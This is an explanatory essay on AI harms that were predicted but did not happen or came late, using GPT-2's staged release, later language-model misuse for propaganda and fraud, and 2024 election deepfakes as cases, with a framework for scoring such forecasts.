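# AI failures that were predicted and did not happen, or mattered less than feared

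## What counts as a predicted failure that did not happen

Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and journalists have published many forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) would go wrong or be misused. Some of the predicted harms happened, while others never did, came years late, or did much less damage than expected. In a well-known example from February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text by predicting the next word), for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam as possible uses. Nine months later, the company released the full model and reported, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, concluded in a 2024 issue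 of the newsletter *Import AI* (*Import AI 375*) that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that it had mattered less than OpenAI expected.

Whether the 2019 warning was wrong depends on how one interprets it and on why the harm did not occur for so long.

A named-route prediction says by what steps an AI system will cause harm, so an investigator can check each step. One example is the forecast that fraudsters will use a language model to write phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up their passwords) in bulk. An unnamed-route argument holds that harm is likely although nobody can say by which steps it will come. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes an example from a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI: the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart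 AI under present conditions is "that literally everyone on Earth will die". Because such an argument gives no steps to check, a record of named-route predictions is at most indirect evidence for or against it.

A miss is a prediction that named how a harm would come about, where the harm did not occur by the time the forecaster implied or was much smaller than forecast. A prediction can be a miss even if the reasoning behind it was sound. For example, if an engineer correctly warns that a bridge will collapse and so persuades the city to close and repair it, the warning still counts as a miss.

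### Five explanations of an absent harm

Researchers studying health and environmental regulation faced this sorting problem before anyone in AI did. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent), that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected to an earlier publication of the same count, arguing that its criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real, for instance by treating an ambiguous statistical association as a known cause. If Cox is right,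 four is too low by an unknown amount. Either way, much of the result depends on the criteria, which is a reason to decide beforehand what evidence would support each explanation. Five explanations cover most cases in AI forecasting.

The mechanism may have been wrong, because one step in the forecast does not work or nobody has a reason to take it. Evidence for this would be a fair trial, in which people had the system, the motive and the time, and took the step, but the harm did not follow. The American swine flu scare of 1976, one of Hansen and Tickner's four, comes close to this. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill with a new strain of flu and one of them died. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, so health officials expected another, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people out of 200 million got the vaccine, and the epidemic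 never came. The vaccine can hardly have prevented it when four fifths of the population went without, so the rule that a new strain brings an epidemic had failed.

A predicted harm may also arrive late, well after the forecast implied and usually with stronger systems. The conclusive evidence for this is the harm itself, happening in the way the forecaster described. Until then, a late harm is hard to distinguish from one whose predicted mechanism was mistaken, though there are partial signs, such as a step that used to fail now working in tests, a falling cost per attempt, or small cases beginning to appear. This explanation is the easiest to abuse, because anyone can defend any forecast by saying "not yet". Someone who relies on it ought to give a new date, or a level of capability at which they would abandon the forecast.

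A prevented harm is a predicted harm that did not occur because people acted on the warning. One natural way to test whether action prevented a harm is to compare places that acted with places that did little. The Y2K bug shows that this comparison is useful but can mislead. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 they might have read the date as 1900. Governments and firms spent perhaps 500 billion US dollars on checking and repair, and almost nothing broke. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money was wasted, because places that had spent little also had almost no failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and small businesses and schools that had done no repairs opened in January 2000 with few problems or none. Consultants at the Gartner Group had also estimated that 35 per cent of failures would come during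 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by that estimate none should have been expected in 2000 either.

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software makers sent out their patches worldwide, which protected even the countries and firms that had not prepared. If so, Italy was never a proper comparison. Quiggin answered a similar argument by arguing that the case for the spending rested on the need to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that checking a lift in Sydney could not protect a lift in Italy. Both points seem sound, for different parts of the problem. Shared patches could well have prevented failures in widely sold software, but they do not explain why lifts and production lines that nobody had examined kept working. For those, the better explanation is that the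 predicted mechanism was wrong. Quiggin also noticed that those who called for comprehensive repairs ran little risk, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. People who warn about AI failures have the same incentive. A claim of prevention therefore needs evidence from somebody other than the people who gave the warning, or at least evidence that could have contradicted them.

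A displaced harm is one that the technology caused in a different form from the one predicted. Clark's example is low-grade text that people generate to earn money online. Clark thought this was probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024, but OpenAI's list of malicious uses did not include it. Finding displaced harm means checking complaints, court cases and incident records for the technology as a whole, not only for the harm that was forecast. Hansen and Tickner described similar cases, in which critics had dismissed a hazard after looking at only one of its effects, such as a single type of cancer, when there was evidence for others. It remains open how much credit a forecaster deserves for warning of propaganda when the harm turned out to be junk text. The concern was justified, but the forecast got the form of the harm wrong, and a defence built against propaganda may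 do nothing about junk text.

Last, the harm may have happened unseen. OpenAI conceded in November 2019 that it could not be aware of all threats. It therefore matters who was looking and whether they would have noticed. According to a US government council that Quiggin quotes, surveys before the Y2K date change found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K glitches, while the public knew of virtually none of them. Hansen and Tickner describe how people in health regulation mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Surveys, audits of a random sample and later prosecutions can reveal hidden cases. But the Y2K glitches stayed out of sight because they were small and staff fixed them quickly. Unseen harm is a less plausible explanation when the predicted harm was large and sudden, because such harm is hard to hide. Harm is much easier to overlook when it is slow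 or scattered, or when its victims have reason to keep quiet.

More than one explanation can fit the same forecast. According to Clark, the misuses of GPT-2's kind of technology came later than predicted, and the main nuisance it caused was different from the harm predicted.

### Why warnings are hard to score

OpenAI introduced its list of misuses with the words "We can also imagine", and added that it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision. This was an honest account of what the company believed, but it is nearly impossible to judge as a right or wrong forecast because OpenAI gave no date, probability or scale for any of the misuses.

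Political commentary has the same problem, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, has complained about it for years. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described pundits who present a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015) reports that when Tetlock's project asked panels of readers to turn vague phrases about likelihood into numbers, the possible meanings of a phrase like "distinct possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

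Readers can also mistake a statement about what "could" or "can" happen for a forecast. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to write natural sentences about a range of values. For laptop batteries that run for between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, which is usually an unlikely outcome. Yet in another experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe something probable. A researcher who writes that a model can produce propaganda may therefore mean the far end of what is possible, while readers will take it as a forecast. Some predictions failed only as the audience understood them, so it helps to separate the forecaster's own words from later retellings when judging a case.

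"Propagandists could use AI to flood social media with fake posts" is a vague prediction. A precise version, with figures chosen only for illustration, would be "There is a 30 per cent chance that, by the end of 2021, a large social media company will report removing at least 10,000 accounts that posted text from a language model." Anyone could check this version on 1 January 2022, because it gives an event, a size, a date, a probability and a place to look for the answer. However, the company might fail to spot the accounts or decide not to report them, and the forecast would then count as a miss even though the harm had occurred. Even then, people would have a definite claim to argue about.

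Some AI forecasters now publish dated forecasts and grade them later. The scenario "AI 2027" predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software. Its publisher, AI Futures Project, later called progress on the test surprisingly slow in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of these dated forecasts are about progress and business, but harms can be forecast in the same way. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the same publisher, includes a still-open forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, meaning the numbers that make up a system its owner keeps private. Few of the well-known warnings about AI took this form.

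### Questions for each case

For every case, we therefore ask who predicted what, in which words, how firmly, and by when they expected the harm. We also ask what people observed afterwards, how hard anyone had looked, and which of the five explanations fits best: wrong mechanism, wrong date, prevention, displacement, or harm that nobody saw. Where the forecaster gave no date, we have to infer one from the context, such as a coming election or a decision to withhold a particular model, which makes the verdict weaker.

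Predictions of events that did not happen can be judged partly by the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of fifty events a 20 per cent chance and about ten happen, that forecaster is well calibrated. The forty that did not happen do not count against the forecaster, because that is about the number to expect. Nobody can work out the calibration of someone who wrote only that events "could" happen, because "could" does not give a probability.

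A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose investigators search for nine months and find no propaganda campaign that used GPT-2. Suppose also that the chance of finding nothing was 95 per cent if the model was useless for propaganda and 50 per cent if it was a powerful tool. The likelihood ratio is then 95 divided by 50, or 1.9, in favour of "useless". A reader who began at even odds would move modestly, to odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66 per cent. If the investigators were so badly placed that they had a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing even if the model was a powerful tool, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and the empty search is almost no evidence that the model was useless.

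### The seven cases

The first case is GPT-2 and machine-written disinformation. The others are deepfakes (images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) in elections; driverless cars that must choose whom to hit, or that misread road signs that someone has altered; models that get worse because they learn from their own output; machines that obey instructions too literally; chatbots that help people make biological weapons; and AI hacking, where the forecast looked wrong for years but no longer does. Experts still disagree about several of these cases, so some verdicts are firmer than others.

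Each of these seven forecasts was vivid, described how the harm would come about, and reached people well outside the field. Enough has happened since to compare each one with events. Each is included because at some point it looked wrong, which excludes forecasts of harms that arrived on time and as predicted. The share of misses among the seven therefore doesn't show how often warnings about AI fail.

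## GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written disinformation

GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model wrote reasonable text in about half of its attempts on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

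The misuses that worried OpenAI ranged from "Generate misleading news articles" to "Automate the production of spam/phishing content". The company wrote that systems like GPT-2, together with fake images, audio and video, were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". For this to cause serious harm, cheaper text has to lead people to produce more deceptive text, and the extra text has to do damage. Investigators have since found plenty of evidence for the first step and much less for the second, at least with propaganda.

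### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI wrote that it was holding GPT-2 back because of "concerns about malicious applications", and it called the decision an experiment. The better-known description of the model as "too dangerous" came from the press. Dozens of outlets used it, according to The Next Web, a technology news site that thought the coverage absurd. Company representatives later said that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but were not sure that it was safe, and that they were worried about text generators in general more than about this one.

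OpenAI was partly responsible for the misreading. Half of its email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such systems, and The Next Web complained that these were separate stories. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the press strategy on the day of the announcement in the 80,000 Hours interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Clark said that most makers of a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil would not open their publicity with the leak, but that OpenAI had done roughly that in the hope of a better public discussion.

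The headlines therefore implied that this particular model would do serious damage once released. That is a bolder forecast than the company made, and a much easier one to refute.

### The objections of 2019

Many researchers disliked the decision. In a post that Packt Hub reproduced, Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science while other groups were doing similar work. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also generate fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, pointed out that journalists, but no researchers Gardner knew of, had seen results from the large model before its announcement.

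LeCun's joke has a serious point, which is that people already write disinformation, so a machine makes a difference only by saving labour or improving quality. Gardner's complaint also matters, because outsiders could not check how good the full model was. Whether OpenAI was seeking publicity has no bearing on whether the harm would occur. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been easier to generate and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

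Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, took OpenAI's worry seriously and tried to work out what withholding the model would achieve. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month on ten rented servers for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error, so the delay would last at least a couple of months. He thought this delay was worth having, and compared it to the practice of computer security researchers, who help people prepare for a flaw before publishing the details.

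But a cost of 100,000 dollars would stop a small laboratory, not a government, and Howard expected the likeliest abuser to be a foreign power. Withholding the model could therefore leave defenders unable to study a tool that attackers had. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release it, but was "sure it will be used maliciously" and that it would influence public debate on a massive scale. OpenAI's announcement made no forecast as firm as this.

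### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its outright refusal with a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions while outside partners studied the effects. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four model sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
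| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last doubling in size raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing the full model. In an earlier Cornell test, which OpenAI reported in August, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Both tests measured whether a text looks believable, but could not show whether it changes anyone's mind or whether anyone would bother to spread it.

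OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose machines wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts, and a detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts are false positives. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, that share drops to about one in eleven. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

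The most alarming of the partners' results came from the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on chosen texts, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The study showed that an extremist group could do this, but not that any group had done it or would gain from it.

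OpenAI reported in November that it had no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. This is weak evidence about the full model because OpenAI had only just published it. However, another group had already released a copy, OpenGPT-2, and OpenAI's next largest version had been public for about three months. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely if the generated text became more reliable and coherent, a prediction that has held up well.

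### What people did with GPT-3

From June 2020, customers used GPT-3, a much stronger successor to GPT-2, through OpenAI's own servers. This let staff watch for abuse, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that in the first two years the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for purposes that ranged far beyond political disinformation.

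OpenAI first aimed its rules and detection systems at the dangers that it and outside researchers expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code. The misuse it encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. In its early risk assessments, OpenAI had given both less prominence than influence operations, which are covert campaigns by governments or hired firms to sway opinion.

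OpenAI capped the length of what GPT-3 could write because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long texts and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts, which a length cap does not prevent, might be the greater risk, because propagandists can use them to make misleading content look popular.

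OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so outsiders cannot tell what share was political. Its systems checked for political content from the start, which makes it less likely that a large amount went undetected.

### Clark's second look

In 2024, Clark gave one reason why the listed misuses had come so late. OpenAI's staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, and pictured an attacker with their own skills and money. Few such attackers exist, even within intelligence agencies. OpenAI released GPT-2 as code and model weights. A spammer needed some technical ability to run it and patience to sort the good output from the bad, and could hire a cheap human writer instead. In Clark's account, abuse grew once products such as ChatGPT let anyone type a request in plain language. A forecaster who assumes an unusually capable attacker may describe the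 misuse correctly and still get the date wrong by years, because the date depends on when ordinary offenders can easily use the tool.

Clark also suspects that the restriction backfired. Other groups saw OpenAI break with the custom of publishing models and built their own, including Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover, partly to prove the company wrong. However, OpenAI reported in August 2019 that although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. OpenGPT-2 soon followed. Grover's makers and the company Hugging Face had also adopted staged release. The restriction may have provoked some people to copy GPT-2 and persuaded others to hold back, and there is no way to know which effect was larger. It could not have lasted in any case, because on Clark's rough figures the cost of training such a model fell from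 $100,000 to $500 in five years.

Clark also regretted the gaps in OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI had tested how its synthetic news compared with real news, but it had no experiment behind "impersonate others online". GPT-2 was again an obvious comparison in 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The better question in such cases is whether the developer has shown the model doing the harmful thing, and OpenAI had not done so for most of the misuses it listed in 2019. A sceptic's point that the last famous case of a withheld model ended quietly settles little, as does a defender's reply that the misuses came in the end.

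### Propaganda and scams in 2025 and 2026

Criminals and propagandists now use language models routinely. The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) included a probable job scam from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and attempts at covert influence with possible links to Russia and Iran. All of these are close to the misuses listed in 2019.

Most of the propaganda has found few readers. OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and in one community, to 6. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two campaigns of Chinese origin, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1 because most of the posts had drawn little or no response.

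A small natural experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked user who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most successful got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57, from an account with 827 followers. ChatGPT wrote both, so the size of the audience probably made the difference. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and the comparison doesn't test AI text against human text. The result does fit the wider pattern, in which GPT-2's successors made text easier to produce, though that was already easy and the hard part is getting an audience.

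The same report describes an operation that went ahead although ChatGPT refused to help plan it. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked for a plan for a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Some weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. Even so, the anti-Takaichi videos that investigators could find on YouTube had single-digit views.

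More worrying evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation behind a sham think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 and the Iranian one Category 4, when few earlier operations had risen above 1 or 2. In February it had put two others at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites had printed their articles. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium outlets, though readers seldom reacted to them. The Russians circulated a fake recording of a supposed water company employee saying that Bolivia's government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

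It is unclear how much of this was due to machine-written text. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They did use it to forge leaked documents. But much of what the think tank published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operation with the highest rating so far therefore depended heavily on deceived human staff.

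The Breakout Scale also measures how far a message travels, but a message can travel far without persuading anybody. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

Cheap, fluent messages are worth more to a fraudster than to a propagandist, because a fraudster can make money from one victim in thousands while a propagandist has to persuade many people. In its February report OpenAI described a network, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed them on to human staff, who used ChatGPT to press them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought it likely that the network was defrauding hundreds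 of people a month. Another group invented law firms and impersonated the FBI's internet crime centre to rob people who had already lost money to fraud. It used ChatGPT most often for translation. The estimates of damage come largely from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify them. Romance fraud is also much older than AI, and it is unclear from these cases how many of the victims the gangs would have caught without it.

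Some of the harm has taken a form missing from the 2019 list, which included only misuses where the model wrote something. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance among its seven areas of harm, and there the model is used mainly to read. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a religious affairs intelligence office in China that used to need many teams of analysts. It now runs as a single office, where an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month.

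### Miss, late arrival or displaced harm?

The warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself. The full model has been free to download since November 2019, and Clark, who was well placed to know of a wave of abuse, attributes the later misuse mostly to better systems. This conclusion is fairly firm, although small-scale spam could have gone unnoticed because nobody can monitor a downloaded model. Prevention explains little of the outcome, because OpenAI withheld the full version for only nine months and the feared flood did not follow its release.

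OpenAI's warning about language models in general came true, but late. People now use them for spam, impersonation and fraud much as OpenAI described, but weak models and awkward tools delayed this misuse. OpenAI had given no date, but it had thought the danger near enough to justify withholding a model, and the misuse came later than that decision implied.

Only half of the forecast about disinformation, the misuse that got the most attention, has come true. Machine-written propaganda exists, but the large effect on public opinion has not shown up, most likely because the forecast overestimated the cost of writing and underestimated the difficulty of finding an audience. The conclusion about public opinion is the least secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only their own users, few people have measured effects on opinion, and the operations of October 2026 reached further than nearly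 all earlier ones. Junk content and automated surveillance are displaced harms, and a reader who prepared only for the dangers on the 2019 list would not have been ready for them.

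## Deepfakes and elections, 2024 to 2026

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT made generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) easy for anyone to use. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". According to Calvet-Bademunt's review of the scare, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb".

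*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In a survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

Few of these people said how large the harm would be. Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that AI-generated misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election" but that the size of the effect was unknown. Taken literally, this forecast would be correct if there were any effect at all, however small.

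Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* describes a more specific scenario, in which someone releases a hard-to-debunk fake of a candidate, or a false message that discourages voting, just before the vote. To decide an election, the fake has to look or sound real, reach many voters within days, convince them, and change enough votes to exceed the winner's margin.

### The 78 cases

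Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". To check, they analyzed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide, and the Knight First Amendment Institute published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" classified each case by whether somebody had meant to deceive. It counted a fabricated clip of a candidate as deceptive, but not satire, a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question. Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted to improve their campaign material rather than mislead anyone. Journalists in Venezuela used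 AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages to voters and had a clone of his own voice read them out.

Of the other 39 cases, 35 were attempts at political deception and four were financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing any of the 39 without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

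Cheap fakes, meaning misleading media made without AI, were also far more common than AI fakes. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict victory for his rival, Narendra Modi. In the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election, cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one. The ratio was about ten to one at an Indian fact-checking organisation and over twenty to one in Bangladesh.

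The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, studied the 2024 British, French and European elections and found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results, according to Calvet-Bademunt. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* concluded that AI propaganda was still too poor to make much difference.

Counts like these have weaknesses. WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had recognised as AI. A fake that fooled everyone would be missing, and so would most voice messages passed around in private chats. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the database may have many gaps, but they point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133 entries. A count also leaves out audience size, and one fake that ten million people see may matter more than seven that hardly anyone sees. The cost estimates apply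 only to single items. At a few hundred dollars each, ten thousand different videos would cost millions. AI makes a campaign of that size affordable, but nobody found one in 2024.

Some of the most prominent political uses of AI were not deceptive in the ordinary sense. In Indonesia, the party Golkar released an AI-generated video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Golkar also supported Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency soon afterwards (NPR, 2024). Prabowo is a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, and his campaign had used AI to present him as a likeable cartoon figure. No viewer could have mistaken the cartoon for a real recording, but it may have helped him more than a deepfake could have. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an artist could have drawn such a cartoon for very little money.

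### The New Hampshire robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, up to 20,000 voters received an automated phone call telling them not to vote in it. The voice was an AI clone of President Biden's. Alarmed headlines followed, and the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, fined the person responsible $6 million.

This is the best-known case that resembled the forecast. A convincing voice delivered a false message meant to keep people at home, only days before a vote. It also avoided the usual difficulty of finding an audience, because an automated caller can ring thousands of people who never chose to follow the sender.

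Nobody has shown that the call kept many voters at home. If one in a hundred of the 20,000 recipients had obeyed it, 200 people would have stayed home. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that listeners had to believe the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. Every recipient also heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. Such calls had been against the rules for years, and the regulator enforces those rules whether or not the caller used AI.

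### Why fakes change few votes

Simon and Altay, who study communication and misinformation, argue that deepfakes mattered less than feared because AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but does little to help them influence voters. To affect an election, a fake has to reach people, hold their attention, change what they believe, and then change how they vote.

Simon and Altay regard reach as the main bottleneck. Voters have limited time and already get more campaign messages than they can take in. Most people follow politics through a few sources they trust, and those sources would damage themselves by passing on fakes. Realism also adds little when viewers don't know the source. Simon and Altay argue that a bad smartphone video shared by the BBC has far more influence than a sharp one from an average social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

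Those who do see a political message seldom change their minds. Simon and Altay rely here on field experiments, in which researchers give a real campaign's messages to some randomly chosen voters and not to others, and then compare the two groups:

- Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, and estimated an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero.
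- Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month campaign on social media that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each. It had small effects on turnout, much smaller than commentators tend to assume.
- Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the Facebook and Instagram feeds of some users for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, on how people felt about the candidates, or on several other measures.

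The field experiments give strong results for ordinary advertising but only indirect evidence about the most damaging kind of deepfake, because no ethics board would let researchers test one on real voters before an election. Campaign advertisements mostly repeat what voters have already heard, while a fake recording in which a candidate seems to accept a bribe would be news, and real scandals sometimes end careers.

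Simon and Altay also argue that a larger supply of false stories would mostly give the people who look for them more material they already agree with. Most of the fear about AI assumed that lies that were easier to produce would mean more lies and more deceived voters. But there were already more false stories than anyone could read, and people who want them can find them easily. In the studies that Simon and Altay review, exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small group with strong reasons to look for it. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites.

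Crude fakes remain so common because quality matters little to people who have already made up their minds. Someone who thinks Harris is unfit for office doesn't need a perfect forgery, and someone who admires her will probably reject even a good one. Quality matters most to undecided people, who are also the least likely to look for political fakes.

Supporters of the demand account acknowledge its limits. Kapoor and Narayanan think it fits best in polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally able to reach voters. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information is available. A fake about an obscure local candidate might face no competing information, and is also less likely to be recorded in an international database.

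### Chatbots that change minds

Experiments with chatbot conversations provide the best evidence that persuasion is not always weak. In a typical experiment, people state their opinion, discuss it with a chatbot that argues for a particular position, and then state their opinion again. A chatbot can answer a person's actual objections, which a video or leaflet cannot.

Simon and Altay acknowledge that conversations with AI chatbots can persuade people. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that chatbot conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In other experiments in 2025, these conversations increased support for climate action and lowered prejudice against undocumented immigrants, subjects on which advertisers have long struggled to change people's minds.

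The chatbots seem to persuade by giving relevant facts and specific counterarguments. In the conspiracy study, the model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracies but did not reduce belief in real ones, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. This suggests that a chatbot has an advantage when it argues for something true, but it can also select true facts to support a misleading conclusion.

Tailoring political messages to individuals, which many people feared most, has added little so far. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but those tailored to a reader's personal traits were on the whole no more persuasive than general ones.

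An effect found in an experiment can still disappear in an election. The participants were paid for their time and attention, while a real voter can close the window. Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI can match human persuaders person for person when people have to engage with it, but that campaigns can still expand their traditional methods much more easily. As a hypothetical example, if a conversation wins over 5% of the people who have it, and 2% of voters have one, then one voter in a thousand changes sides. If half of those return to their old opinion before polling day, the figure falls to one in two thousand, and a chatbot run by the other party may offset some of that.

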